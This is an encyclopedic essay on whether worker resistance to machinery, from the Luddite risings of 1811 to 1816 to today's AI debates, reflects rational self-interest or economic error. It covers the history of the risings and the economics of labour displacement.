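# Worker Resistance to Machines and AI: Rational Self-Interest or Luddism?

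## What "Luddite" and "rational" mean in this dispute

Worker resistance to machinery means petitions, strikes, votes or sabotage by people who expect a new machine to take their work or lower their pay. In the best-known case, English textile workers in the Midlands and the North broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never lived. Newspapers called them Luddites, a word now used mostly as an insult for anyone who seems to oppose technology without thinking. Historians and economists disagree about whether workers who fought machines understood their own interests or misunderstood how an economy grows.

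### From a signature to an insult

*'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) retells the story of Ned, an apprentice framework knitter learning to make stockings on a hand-worked frame. Someone found his stockings too loose and told him to "square his needles", meaning adjust the mechanism, but he flattened the mechanism with a hammer. Randall is surprised that angry men signed their threats with the name of such an unheroic figure, and suspects some self-mockery.

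The Times of London was using the word "Luddites" by January 1812, according to *Luddite* (2025), an entry on the etymology site Wordorigins. For more than a century afterwards, the word referred only to those workers. The entry's earliest example of a wider use is from the Houston Chronicle of February 1947, where a columnist denied wanting "a Luddite attitude toward atomic energy". Google's count of words in books shows its use rising roughly 300-fold between 1960 and 2000, though errors in the data make the exact figure doubtful.

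Randall calls the picture of the Luddites as blindly hostile to technology a product of Victorian pride in industry. He dates this contempt earlier than the wider use of "Luddite", but the two dates are compatible because the Victorians could despise the Luddites without yet applying their name to other people. Specialists kept the picture alive too. *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952), a defence of the early labour movement, cites an otherwise excellent 1950 book that dismissed Luddism as a "pointless, frenzied, industrial Jacquerie" (a Jacquerie is a peasant revolt).

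Merriam-Webster's *Word of the Day* (2018) defines "Luddite" both as one of the workmen who destroyed labour-saving machinery and, more broadly, as anyone opposed to technological change. The historical sense describes what certain people did, while the broad sense attributes a state of mind, and whether the Luddites themselves had it is part of the dispute. Writing "Luddite" for the workers of 1811 to 1816 and "luddite" for the general type keeps the two senses apart.

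In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), people now use "Luddite" as an insult for a wide range of positions. James Pethokoukis (2025), an economic commentator, accused US Senate staff of "Luddite legerdemain" over a warning that AI could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs. The staff had reached their figure by asking ChatGPT which tasks a machine could do. *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), a commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, calls three economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology "AI Luddites" over a report in which they supported AI but called for a kind that makes workers' skills more valuable.

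Others have adopted the name. Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a history of the Luddites, told NPR for *Get with the times* (2026), carried by the station WXPR, that real Luddites oppose technology "being used to exploit people". Nichols (2026), in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance*, regretted that Senator Bernie Sanders, attacked for proposing a halt to data centre construction, had answered "I am not a Luddite". In New York that summer, anonymous organisers held a "Summer of Ludd", a week of events that included a class on mending clothes and tutorials on flirting offline, The Free Press reported. Much of this concerns phones and social media rather than the price of stockings. The word has drifted about as far from the Luddites of 1811 in this use as it has as an insult, and using it as praise does no more to settle whether they were right.

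### Three questions inside one word

"Rational" is just as ambiguous. Economists call a choice rational if it serves the chooser's ends, given what the chooser knows. Mokyr (1997) uses the word this way in *The Political Economy of Technological Change* when he argues that reluctance to adopt new technology usually comes from people sensibly pursuing their interests, and that historians need not invoke technophobia to explain it. In ordinary speech, calling workers rational implies that they were right, without specifying about what.

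The workers may have been right to expect a loss, which is a belief about what would happen to their wages and trade, given their age and skill. They may also have been right that resisting could reduce the loss, which is a judgment about means. A petition or a broken frame might stop a machine, delay it, or win better pay while it spread, but resistance might also get a man hanged without achieving anything. Whether society gained from the machine is a separate question. The answer depends on the total effect on everyone, including customers and people not yet born, and that total can be positive even if a particular trade is ruined.

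Middle-aged English artisans were right to expect machines to reduce their earnings during the Industrial Revolution. Mokyr points out that people acquire skills over a lifetime and grow worse at learning new ones, so a machine that makes an old skill worthless permanently lowers an older worker's expected earnings. Factories relied heavily on children and teenagers, who learned quickly and took orders, and older artisans mostly stayed away. Smashing machines did not stop their spread, because the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* gives the standard account that industrialisation greatly raised living standards and life expectancy in the long run. The artisans' children may have shared in those gains, but Mokyr remarks that this was no consolation to the artisans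 themselves.

Mokyr describes how the craft guilds of many European towns came to freeze the methods of their trades. This protected their members but, on his account, held everyone else back.

Much of the dispute consists of people answering one of these questions and claiming to have answered the others. ITIF insists that the adoption of a technology "must be evaluated from society's perspective", not just a single worker's. That is a defensible rule for a government, but it does not show that a robot will leave a cable installer better off. Nichols overreaches in the other direction. He argues that the Luddites correctly foresaw their own impoverishment, then places their modern heirs on the right side of history. Even if the Luddites were right about their trade, it does not follow that the country would have done better without the machines.

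The historian E. P. Thompson, whose *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) did most to restore the Luddites' reputation, was more careful. He wanted to rescue them from "the enormous condescension of posterity" and objected to judging people only by how things later turned out. He allowed that their hostility to industry may have been backward-looking and their conspiracies foolhardy, but argued that their aspirations were valid in terms of their own experience. This is a weaker claim than saying that their forecasts were accurate. It means that society's later gain doesn't decide whether they had a grievance. We need evidence about wages and jobs to show how large that grievance was.

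The losses that workers resist need not be financial. Hobsbawm's workers wanted to protect a customary standard of life that included freedom and dignity. Mokyr, who otherwise reasons quite differently, counts reduced safety, more noise and less authority over one's own work among the losses that people may rationally resist. Some resisters also have motives beyond self-interest. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026), an article on AI in research, ends with the hope that scientists who defend their shared knowledge can show that more than self-interest is at stake. Classifying resistance as either self-interest or luddism leaves out people with such motives, whether or not they are mistaken.

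### The economic terms

A labour-saving technology is a machine or method that produces the same output with fewer hours of work. Suppose ten knitters make 100 pairs of stockings a day, and a new frame lets four of them make the same number. The frame need not eliminate any jobs. If the price falls far enough for customers to buy 250 pairs a day, the workshop needs all ten knitters again. If sales stay at 100 pairs, six knitters become displaced workers, a term that covers anyone whose job or trade a machine has taken over, including those who stay on at lower pay.

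The real wage is pay adjusted for the cost of what workers buy. If a knitter's weekly wage drops from 20 shillings to 18 while the family's usual purchases become 15 per cent cheaper, the real wage rises by about 6 per cent. The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital or land. If a firm's income rises from £100 to £150 while its wage bill rises from £60 to £75, its workers as a group earn a quarter more, but the labour share falls from 60 per cent to 50. An optimist citing the workers' earnings and a pessimist citing the labour share would both be describing the firm accurately.

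Machines also create demand for labour elsewhere. Cheaper stockings leave customers with money for shoes, profits pay for new buildings, and workers are needed to design and mend the frames. These are called offsetting effects. Designing and mending are examples of new tasks, which are work that did not exist before the technology and that people do better than machines. Even large offsetting effects can fail to help the people who were hurt, because the job in the shoe trade may go to a fifteen-year-old in another county.

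Compensation means paying those who lose from a change out of the gains of those who win. Suppose a frame saves 1,000 customers £1 a year each and costs 20 knitters £30 a year each. Customers gain £1,000 and knitters lose £600, a net gain of £400. If every customer gave up 60 pence, it would cover the knitters' losses and leave each customer 40 pence better off. Mokyr grants that this would remove the conflict, but says it rarely happens directly because the losers are hard to identify, their losses are hard to measure, people who expect a payment may try less hard to adapt, and the winners are difficult to organise into paying. He does count welfare systems and farm support as partial compensation.

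Economists have made the vocabulary confusing by calling the offsetting effects a "compensation effect," as Transformer does in its account of the Luddites. In that usage, nobody pays the workers who lose out. "Compensation came eventually" can mean that the knitters received money or that other people found work decades later, and much of the argument about machines depends on which happened.

### Three views of resistance

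On one view, resistance to machines is an economic mistake. A machine that makes the same goods with less labour leaves a country with more to spend and frees workers to make other things. Demand for labour returns in other trades, and after a painful interval displaced workers share in a richer economy. ITIF admits the pain, comparing it to sore muscles after exercise, but its commentary rejects the idea that displacement ends a worker's prospects. On this reasoning, those who block machines protect a particular job but hold back growth that would have raised their own and their children's living standards, and the right response is to help workers train and change jobs.

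Mokyr argues that resistance is rational for the group that resists but harmful to everyone else. Workers can see that a machine will destroy the value of their skills. If the market is going to decide against them, they have reason to band together and shift the decision to a parliament, court, guild or mob that may favor them. Economists call the pursuit of income through political control "rent-seeking", and Mokyr extends the term to avoiding losses. Outsiders pay higher prices and, if enough groups succeed, live in an economy that stops improving.

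The remaining view treats resistance as bargaining over terms. Hobsbawm called it "collective bargaining by riot": breaking an employer's property did for scattered workers without a union what a strike does for organised ones, by making it expensive to refuse their demands. They objected to losing pay, standing and independence, and to a machine so far as it caused those losses. On this view, success is judged by the wages and conditions workers obtained, whether or not the machine stayed. A dispute that ends with the machine in place and the gains divided differently need not make society poorer. The Economic Policy Institute, an American research organisation, takes a related position on AI, asking national policymakers to strengthen workers' bargaining power and leave the details of workplace use to negotiation.

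AI has revived the dispute because it does a great deal of skilled mental work. Writers, lawyers, accountants and illustrators now face the prospect of losing work to machines, as croppers, the skilled finishers of woollen cloth, once did. For the first time, the makers of the machine are among those predicting the loss. Nichols cites a May 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20 per cent. Amodei also described AI as a general substitute for human labour rather than for specific jobs. If that is correct, it weakens the reassurance that displaced workers can move to another trade, because AI may be able to do that work too.

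The threatened groups are also stronger than the Luddites were. Transformer notes that professionals make up a far larger share of the population than ever before and have unusual influence over politics and the press, whereas the textile workers of 1811 had little representation. It still predicts that the professionals' resistance will be noisy and fruitless, because most people stand to gain from cheaper services. But it concedes that the gap between losing work and seeing the offsetting gains could be longer and more severe this time, and "maybe unbridgeable".

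## The Luddite risings of 1811 to 1816

The Luddites came from three trades. Framework knitters began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in March 1811, and croppers in the West Riding of Yorkshire and cotton workers in Lancashire and Cheshire followed early in 1812. Each trade feared a different machine and had its own history of dealing with employers, but all three faced the same slump.

### War, bread and the law

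Britain had been fighting France for most of two decades. From 1807 the government's Orders in Council blockaded European ports under French control. The blockade angered the United States, which closed its ports to British ships in 1809. Randall calls the closure disastrous for Lancashire cotton and Yorkshire wool, both of which had large American markets. By April 1812 Yorkshire merchants estimated that more than £1 million worth of cloth lay unsold in their warehouses.

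The Midlands had been through a separate boom and bust, which the Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, described to MPs in February 1812 (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*). He said that when southern South America opened to British trade about four years earlier, Nottingham manufacturers put every available worker and frame to work. Two years later the market began to fail, and they discharged many of the people they had taken on.

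Food became more expensive as work became scarcer. Navickas reports in *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812* that the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor, and that by May 1812 wheat cost 126 shillings a quarter, double the 1790s average. Roberts (2017) reports in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters* that about two-thirds of framework knitters made coarser goods, and that they earned around seven shillings a week when a large loaf cost more than one shilling. A week's pay therefore bought fewer than seven loaves, before rent or fuel.

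Parliament, fearing a revolution like France's, had also tightened the old bans on collective bargaining, and the Combination Act of 1800 stayed in force until 1824. Unions existed anyway, and the croppers had one of the strongest in the provinces. But workers who wanted better pay or fewer machines had few lawful ways to press for them. They could petition Parliament or ask a sympathetic magistrate to put pressure on employers.

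### Stocking frames in the Midlands

Hosiers, the merchants who dealt in stockings, gave out work to village knitters and paid them by the piece. Most knitters rented their frames by the week and owed the rent even when they had no work. During the boom, people with no other connection to the trade had bought frames to rent out as an investment. This drew in more workers, and the knitters accused these owners of being among the first to cut pay. Some hosiers also paid partly in goods.

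The quarrel over machinery was about the wide frame. A traditional "full-fashioned" stocking came off the frame already shaped, while a wide frame produced a flat sheet of cloth that had to be cut into stocking shapes and sewn up the back. These "cut-ups" were cheap and took little skill, so hosiers could give the work to women and to "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. Knitters said that such shoddy goods would ruin the trade's reputation. They also believed the goods were illegal, because a royal charter of 1663 had allowed their company to destroy frames used for fraudulent work, so a man who smashed a wide frame could believe he was enforcing the law.

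The first protests did no lasting damage. Early in 1811 knitters entered workshops in Arnold, a village north of Nottingham, and disabled frames making cut-ups by removing their jack-wires. Griffin writes in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that they left the wires in local churches as "hostages" until the hosiers agreed to fair prices, properly apprenticed workers and payment in cash. The hosiers refused. On 11 March knitters from the surrounding villages demonstrated in Nottingham, magistrates called out troops, and the crowd dispersed quietly. Later that day a crowd gathered in Arnold and broke 50 or 60 frames.

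After two more weeks of attacks, the hosiers held a public meeting on 26 March. They condemned the violence but recommended that the trade pay "the OLD PRICES" for full-fashioned work. They could only recommend this, since no hosier could compel another to comply. The agreement appears to have held through the summer, when short nights also gave frame-breakers less cover.

Trade worsened in the autumn, more hosiers turned to cut-ups, and the attacks resumed. On the night of 10 November a band attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. The defenders opened fire and killed John Westby, a young widower with two small children. The other attackers withdrew, regrouped and forced their way in. They smashed every wide frame and, in revenge, the furniture, but left the standard frames alone.

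Contemporaries disagreed about why the attackers objected to the wide frames. In December the *Nottingham Review* wrote that men were breaking them "not for being upon any new construction" but because of the worthless goods that hosiers made on them. The Duke of Newcastle, who represented the Crown in the county, told the government that a newly invented machine was letting manufacturers replace men with women. The *Review* was right that the machine was not new, since wide frames had long made pantaloons without dispute, but the duke was right that the employment of women was a grievance. As the winter went on, Luddites also destroyed standard frames that were working below the agreed price, and some that women operated. Evidently they cared more about the price of the work and who did it than about the design of the frame. Roberts interprets the attacks on women's frames as a defence of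 a male trade, a motive that fits poorly with the Luddites' appeals to fairness.

The hosiers gave way again in November, when a meeting in Nottingham moved its prices closer to what the workmen wanted and some silk hosiers added sixpence a pair for black silk hose. The workmen published a letter of thanks listing the firms that had signed. The list implied that Luddites would spare those firms' frames and that other firms' frames were at risk. On 4 December the hosiers offered to consider proposals if the disorder ended, and a newspaper printed the 1805 price list as a reference. Violence fell off briefly, then returned when it became clear that many hosiers would ignore any agreement. In Derbyshire, by contrast, the hosiers of Derby made concessions just over a week after the first attacks. Roberts believes that this largely confined Luddism there to villages near the Nottinghamshire border.

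On 1 February 1812 the *Nottingham Journal* reported that Luddites had destroyed nearly 100 frames in the previous seven days. Roberts counts 151 incidents in the two main phases, March to April 1811 and October 1811 to February 1812, 124 of them in Nottinghamshire. Some of the 151 were arson attacks or threatening letters. Contemporary estimates put the total number of frames destroyed at about 1,000, very few of them lace frames.

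The Luddites wrote letters as well as breaking machines. In one, they threatened to hang George Rowbottom, a hosier at Eastwood, if he gave out any more work except at full price and in full fashion. A declaration of January 1812 from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest" cited the royal charter and disowned robbers who were using Ludd's name. It offered £2,000 for information about the robbers, the same sum that Nottingham's authorities had set aside to catch the Luddites.

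Historians disagree about how disciplined the movement was. Randall stresses that its violence was graduated and that it constantly returned to negotiation. Roberts, who concentrates on the villages, found parties that swelled into crowds of 200 or 300, thefts from the homes of people whose frames they broke, and levies spent on drink. Some of the rank and file went on breaking frames while their leaders negotiated. In Mansfield, Luddites stabbed a woman who tried to protect her frames and left her for dead. But Roberts also considers frame-breaking a rational choice for villagers who had little organisation and no realistic way to strike. It cost the owner money and stopped other knitters from using the frame to undercut the agreed price. The phrase "collective bargaining by riot" fits this part of the story best, although the victims were often other knitters.

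### Shearing frames in Yorkshire

A cropper finished woollen cloth by cutting its raised nap with hand-held shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. Two machines threatened this work. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, explains that the gig mill raised the nap to make it easier to cut, and the shearing frame cut it. Machine-finished cloth was not as good, but it took much less skill to produce. The knitters had disputed how their employers used a familiar machine, whereas the croppers faced machinery that would end their trade once it became common.

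The croppers had tried the law first. A mid-sixteenth-century statute from the reign of Edward VI banned the gig mill, and another barred employers from hiring workers who had not served an apprenticeship. The croppers asked Parliament to keep these laws, while the large manufacturers campaigned for repeal. After enquiries in 1803 and 1806, Parliament repealed the laws in 1809. William Cartwright and other mill owners then installed more shearing frames. When the slump came, smaller master dressers, who ran the finishing shops, could not match the machines' costs with hand labour, and some reluctantly bought frames of their own.

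Randall argues that the croppers no longer had anyone to negotiate with, so their letters were blunter. In one, they told a Mr Smith, near Holmfirth, to take down his "detestable Shearing Frames" within a week or 300 men would come and burn his buildings.

The attacks began on 22 February 1812 in villages near Huddersfield. About a hundred men with blackened faces surrounded a workshop at Marsh, smashed its shearing frames and went on to another at Crosland Moor. Their leader then called the roll by number instead of by name. The raiders generally targeted specific equipment. At Honley, James Brook had already dismantled his new frame because he feared a raid. The men broke it anyway but left his hand shears intact. By early April most of the small masters who had bought frames had either taken them down or lost them.

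After this success the croppers faced a harder problem, because the small shops would have to reinstall their shearing frames or go under as long as the big mills used them. On 9 April a crowd of about 300 wrecked Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury, causing about £700 of damage. A few nights later a large force attacked Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, where soldiers were waiting behind a flagstone breastwork. Under fire from the defenders, the attackers tried sledgehammers and then axes on the doors, and withdrew just as the soldiers were fixing bayonets. Two of the attackers, John Booth and Samuel Hartley, neither of whom had worked in the woollen trade, died of their wounds.

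Some of the croppers then turned to murder. On 18 April gunmen shot at Cartwright on the road and missed. On 28 April others killed William Horsfall, who had mounted cannon at his mill at Marsden and had reportedly boasted that he would ride up to his saddle girths in Luddite blood.

After this, raids for guns largely replaced attacks on mills, and reports of secret oaths and night drilling multiplied. E. P. Thompson believed Luddism came close to revolution. Malcolm Thomis, whose history appeared in 1970, saw little connection between Luddism and radical politics. Randall sees industrial, radical and revolutionary motives mixed in proportions that varied by place and month. Fear is easier to document than revolutionary planning. Navickas quotes the diary of Matthew Tomlinson, a farmer near Wakefield, who guarded his haystacks with a loaded gun while his neighbours dismantled their threshing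 machines. Someone burned a threshing machine at Soothill, about six miles away, on 10 May and was never caught.

The authorities took months to get people to talk about the attacks. In January 1813 a special court at York tried the Yorkshire Luddites, and the state executed George Mellor, one of Horsfall's killers, and others. According to Randall, the mass hangings finally allowed officials to declare General Ludd dead. Public officials received a few more threatening letters afterwards.

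### Steam looms in Lancashire and Cheshire

Edmund Cartwright invented a power loom in the 1780s, but it did not work well, and a Manchester factory that tried an improved version burned down in suspicious circumstances in 1791. By 1811 a power loom could weave coarse cotton profitably, and the larger manufacturers began to build steam-driven weaving factories. Handloom weavers, whose piece rates were already falling, could see that these factories threatened their work at home.

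The weavers too had tried peaceful methods. In 1808 they petitioned Parliament for protection, without result. Soldiers broke up a mass meeting in Manchester, killing two weavers. A two-week strike won a 20 per cent pay rise, which was lost in the slump of 1810. Early in 1812 weavers unsuccessfully asked manufacturers to limit the use of the new looms.

Stockport manufacturers received threatening letters in February. On 14 April a crowd of more than 3,000 forced its way into Goodair's mill there in daylight, destroyed the looms and cut up the cloth on them. Over the next few days two men in women's clothing, calling themselves "General Ludd's wives", led crowds around the district and demanded food and money from householders. Food riots went on at the same time, often involving the same people.

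At Middleton on 20 April, guards fired on a crowd attacking Daniel Burton's mill and fatally wounded five people. The attackers returned the next day with armed miners, failed again to get into the mill and destroyed Burton's house instead. The dead included two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier, and only two cotton workers. Whole communities took part, including many people who did not weave for a living.

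The rioters' one complete success came at Westhoughton, near Bolton, on 24 April. Troops had come out on a report of an attack, found nobody and gone home. The crowd then broke the mill's windows, threw in straw and set the building on fire. The mill and its roughly 170 steam looms burned, at a loss of more than £6,000. Binfield also found evidence that some Luddites were defending cotton spinners' work, so weavers were not the only ones who felt threatened. Magistrates rounded up many suspects, and local machine-breaking largely ended. Binfield argues that the movement faded later in the year partly because dozens of accused men were acquitted at Lancaster and people who took an oath of loyalty received royal pardons.

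### Troops, rewards and the gallows

The government relied on soldiers from the start. Ryder told the Commons that it had sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham between 14 November and 9 December 1811, which he called the largest force ever used against a local disturbance. It added two regiments in January and offered rewards for information, a step it had not taken since 1776.

By May 1812 General Thomas Maitland had about 7,000 men around Manchester, and other commanders had 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire. These regular troops, roughly the 12,000 given in the usual accounts, outnumbered the army Wellington first took to fight the French in the Iberian Peninsula. The historian Robert Reid estimates 35,000 with the local militia included. Maitland kept his men together so that Luddites could not pick off or win over small parties, and he sent out patrols at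 irregular hours. He and the magistrates also recruited spies. Some magistrates interrogated suspects so harshly that Randall believes it probably amounted to torture.

Parliament meanwhile debated a death penalty for frame-breaking. A law of 1788 already punished the offence with up to 14 years' transportation, or exile to a penal colony, but nobody had ever used it successfully. Ryder argued that the fear of death would stop men whom the fear of exile had not. Critics in the debate, which Hansard prints as *Frame Work Bill*, replied that the old penalty had hardly been tested. The authorities struggled to catch anyone, and witnesses reluctant to see a neighbour transported would be more reluctant to see him hanged. A supporter answered that peace would be "cheaply purchased by the forfeiture of a few lives".

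Lord Byron opposed the bill in a speech to the Lords, part of which appears in Hansard's *HL Deb 27 February 1812*. He said that the improved frames let one man do the work of many, left the others to starve, and produced inferior goods fit only for export. He was describing a new labour-saving machine, but the Nottingham wide frame was not one.

*The Frame Breaking Act*, which became law on 20 March 1812, made it punishable by death to break a frame or to force an entry intending to break one. A knitter who knew that someone had damaged a rented frame in his house had 24 hours to tell the owner, if the owner lived nearby, and 48 hours to testify before a magistrate. This provision addressed Ryder's complaint that people who rented frames often helped to destroy them.

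The evidence that the Act worked is weak. Ryder told the Commons on 14 February that the disturbances had stopped more than a week earlier, before the law existed. Nottingham's town clerk, George Coldham, warned that his informants would stop helping him if their evidence could hang a man. The frame-breakers tried that March had acted before the new law, so the court used the old one and transported five of them, whose average age was eighteen. Randall nevertheless believes that the threat of hanging, combined with the extra troops, changed the mood in the Midlands.

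### The knitters' bill

After the attacks failed to produce a lasting agreement, the framework knitters asked Parliament to regulate their trade. Their leader was Gravener Henson, a Nottingham knitter whom some officials suspected of being Ned Ludd. His committee collected more than 10,000 signatures within days. Roberts notes that 2,629 came from the town of Nottingham and only 2,078 from the rest of the county, although most of the county's frames were in the villages. A delegate from the village of Basford complained that the men sent to London were "lace and plain silk hands" and that the campaign was neglecting the coarser, badly paid work. Some petitioners were also frame-breakers, but the petition did not represent both groups equally.

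A Commons committee heard the knitters and then the hosiers, and moved towards the hosiers' position. In its second report, which Luddite Bicentenary summarises in *The second Parliamentary report into the Framework-knitters petitions is released* (2012), the committee accepted that workmen suffered various deductions from their pay but doubted that laws could prevent them. It held that trade should be left "as much as possible to find its own level". It recommended dropping several clauses on hosiery, keeping rules for lace, and letting the law expire early in 1815 unless Parliament renewed it. Stocking knitters, who had suffered most and broken nearly all the frames, would have gained little from the remaining clauses.

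The House of Lords rejected the Framework-knitters Bill on 24 July 1812. Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) reprints the debate, in which four lords spoke, all against the bill. The Earl of Lauderdale said that a minimum wage would harm the people it was meant to help, because masters would dismiss workers in slack times rather than pay it. He also thought it monstrous to ban a cheap article that customers wanted, both in Britain and abroad. Byron had said that the cheap goods could not be sold at home, and neither man offered figures. The prime minister, Lord Liverpool, said that British industry owed its lead to machinery and that legislators should leave it alone.

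Lauderdale's warning about jobs was serious in a year when orders were scarce. But none of the four speakers addressed the deductions from pay that the Commons committee had acknowledged eight days earlier. The House put off the bill for three months, the customary way of rejecting it.

### The last attacks

Frame-breaking returned to the Midlands on a smaller scale in 1814 and again in 1816. In the best-known raid, on the night of 28 June 1816, James Towle led a band against Heathcoat and Boden's lace mill at Loughborough. Several of the men lived in villages about twenty miles away. Someone tried to kill a workman guarding the building, and seven men were eventually hanged for their part in the raid.

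Thomis regards these later Luddites as close to professional criminals because others had hired them for the job. Roberts disagrees, citing parish and trial records. Towle was a knitter with three or four children too young to earn. He had recently been out of work, and he used a pawnbroker's evidence that his breeches were in pawn on the night of the attack to dispute a witness who said he was wearing them. Several members of the band were related, and some had been breaking frames since 1811. Poor knitters got by partly by stealing and poaching, so a criminal record did not make a man an outsider in his village.

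Parliament replaced the 1812 Act with a second *Frame Breaking Act* in December 1813. In 1817, after the Loughborough raid, it brought back the death penalty with the law *Punishment of persons destroying stocking or lace frames*.

### What each region had by the end

The Midlands knitters came closest to getting what they wanted. They won promises of better prices in March and November 1811, and hosiers in Derby made concessions quickly. But firms could leave the Nottingham agreements at will, and the Lords refused to make any of them binding. Hosiers were still selling cut-ups in the 1830s. In Arnold the share of people receiving poor relief rose from 12 per cent in 1813 to 36 per cent in 1816–17, and in Basford it rose from 3.4 to 33 per cent. Those figures reflect the postwar depression as well as conditions in the stocking trade, so they do not measure the damage done by wide frames.

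The Yorkshire croppers cleared shearing frames out of most of the small workshops, and the master dressers did not try to reinstall them in the following months. The fortified mills kept theirs, so the croppers had delayed the frames in one part of the trade but still faced them in the rest. They had also lost men in the attack on Rawfolds Mill and to hangings at York.

In Lancashire and Cheshire the crowds destroyed one steam-weaving factory and frightened another, Burton's at Middleton, into stopping its looms, but manufacturers made no agreement to limit power looms. The limited relief that reached all three regions in 1812 came largely from other causes. The government withdrew the Orders in Council, which merchants and manufacturers had also petitioned against, and food prices fell somewhat.

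## The view that resistance is an economic mistake

When Lord Liverpool told the Lords in 1812 to leave machinery alone, economists were working out why this might benefit workers too. They thought a labour-saving machine moves work between trades without reducing the total amount of work.

David Ricardo, the most influential economist of his day, held this view for years and explained it well even in the chapter where he gave it up. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he imagined a machine that lets the same workers make four times as many stockings when customers want only twice as many. Half the workers must then leave the trade. But the capital that paid them still exists and its owner wants a profit from it, so he will hire them to make something else. He can count on finding buyers because, as Adam Smith had observed, people can eat only so much food, but their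 desire for clothes, furniture and houses has no limit.

The lump-of-labour fallacy is economists' name for the contrary belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every hour a machine saves is an hour lost to some worker. The historical record does not fit this belief well. *AI and Jobs* (Bessen 2018) estimates that output per hour in American cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold between 1810 and 2011. If the quantity of work were fixed, even a small part of that gain, repeated across the economy, would have left nearly everyone idle. Bessen also found that of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Most machines took over only part of a job.

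### Four ways for work to return

The offsetting effects explain how an economy can absorb workers whom a machine displaces. The most direct is cheaper goods. When a machine cuts the cost of a product, competition pushes down the price and customers buy more. The trade then needs more workers for the tasks the machine cannot do, and trades that use the product need more workers too. For example, cheap yarn made work for weavers. Of the offsetting effects, this one is the most likely to give work back to the same people in the same place.

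Customers who already have all the stockings they want can spend the saving on other things. How much work this spending creates depends on what they buy. Ricardo pointed out that a landlord who spends his income on servants employs many more people than one who spends it on carriages and costly furniture.

Investment creates new work more slowly. Lower costs raise profits, at least until competitors copy the machine, and owners put part of the extra profit into workshops and equipment that other people must build and run. Ricardo came to rely on this effect more than any other, because savings recur every year and add up. The owner may, however, invest in another town or country.

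The remaining effect is the creation of new tasks, such as driving a locomotive. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, consider new tasks a more powerful remedy than the growth of existing work. But they find that new tasks were not central to British industry until at least the railways of the 1830s, and were not widespread until after about 1850, when a cropper aged forty in 1812 would have been nearly eighty.

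### When a lower price saves the jobs

Whether cheaper goods can save a trade's own jobs depends on how strongly customers respond to the price. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent.

Suppose a new loom halves the labour needed for each yard of cloth. If wages made up 60 per cent of the price and the loom itself costs little, the price can fall by 30 per cent. If the price elasticity of demand is 2, sales rise to 0.7⁻² = 2.04 times their old level. Each yard takes half the labour, so employment is 2.04 × 0.5 = 1.02 times its old level, and the trade keeps its jobs. If the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise to only 1.20 times their old level, employment falls to 0.60 times its old level, and four weavers in ten must find other work.

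| Price elasticity of demand | Sales if the price falls 30% | Jobs if the price falls 30% | Jobs if the price falls 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1.02 | 2.00 |

*Sales and jobs are multiples of their level before the loom, which halves the labour per yard in every case.*

If the price falls by 30 per cent, the elasticity of demand must be about 1.94 for the trade to keep the same number of jobs. If the price falls in the same proportion as the labour per yard, as in Bessen's model, the elasticity need only be 1. Job losses are therefore more likely when an owner keeps part of the saving as profit, because the price falls less and attracts fewer new customers.

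Bessen's *Automation and jobs* applied this reasoning to two centuries of American data. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles grew nearly 30-fold, but consumption of cotton cloth grew 100-fold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. He puts the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. The elasticity of demand for steel and cars also fell from high to almost zero. His explanation for cloth is that the average adult in the early nineteenth century owned one set of clothing, while by the middle of the twentieth most people had full closets. After that, better machines cut jobs. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of the later losses.

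This is strong evidence that employment in an industry can grow for a century while the industry automates, but weaker evidence about the people the machines displaced. Farm families had made much of America's early cloth at home, so some of the mills' new jobs probably went to people other than those whose work had lost its value. Bessen warns that moving between jobs can be highly disruptive. His model also assumes that machines make workers more productive, and he accepts that demand for the product no longer protects a job when a machine replaces the worker completely.

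### Cotton spinning after the riots of 1779

The optimists' best British evidence comes from cotton spinning. A spinner at a wheel could make only one thread at a time. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, patented in 1770, let one person make sixteen or more, and Richard Arkwright's water-powered roller machines made stronger yarn in factories. Acemoglu and Johnson report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours after 1780 and about 300 by 1795.

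In the autumn of 1779 a crowd destroyed the machinery in a mill that Arkwright and his partners owned at Birkacre, near Chorley in Lancashire. The next spring Lancashire's cotton spinners petitioned Parliament against the machines. According to Daniels's *The early English cotton industry* (1920), the spinners' witnesses said that a woman with a single spindle had earned 10 to 15 pence a day sixteen years earlier and now earned 3 to 5. The manufacturers' witnesses largely accepted that figure, but said that a woman working a jenny could earn 24 to 30 pence a day, that the cotton trade had doubled in ten years, and that weavers' wages had gone up. The Commons sided with the manufacturers. Daniels agreed with them that machines had done little of the damage, and blamed the American war, which had cut off export markets.

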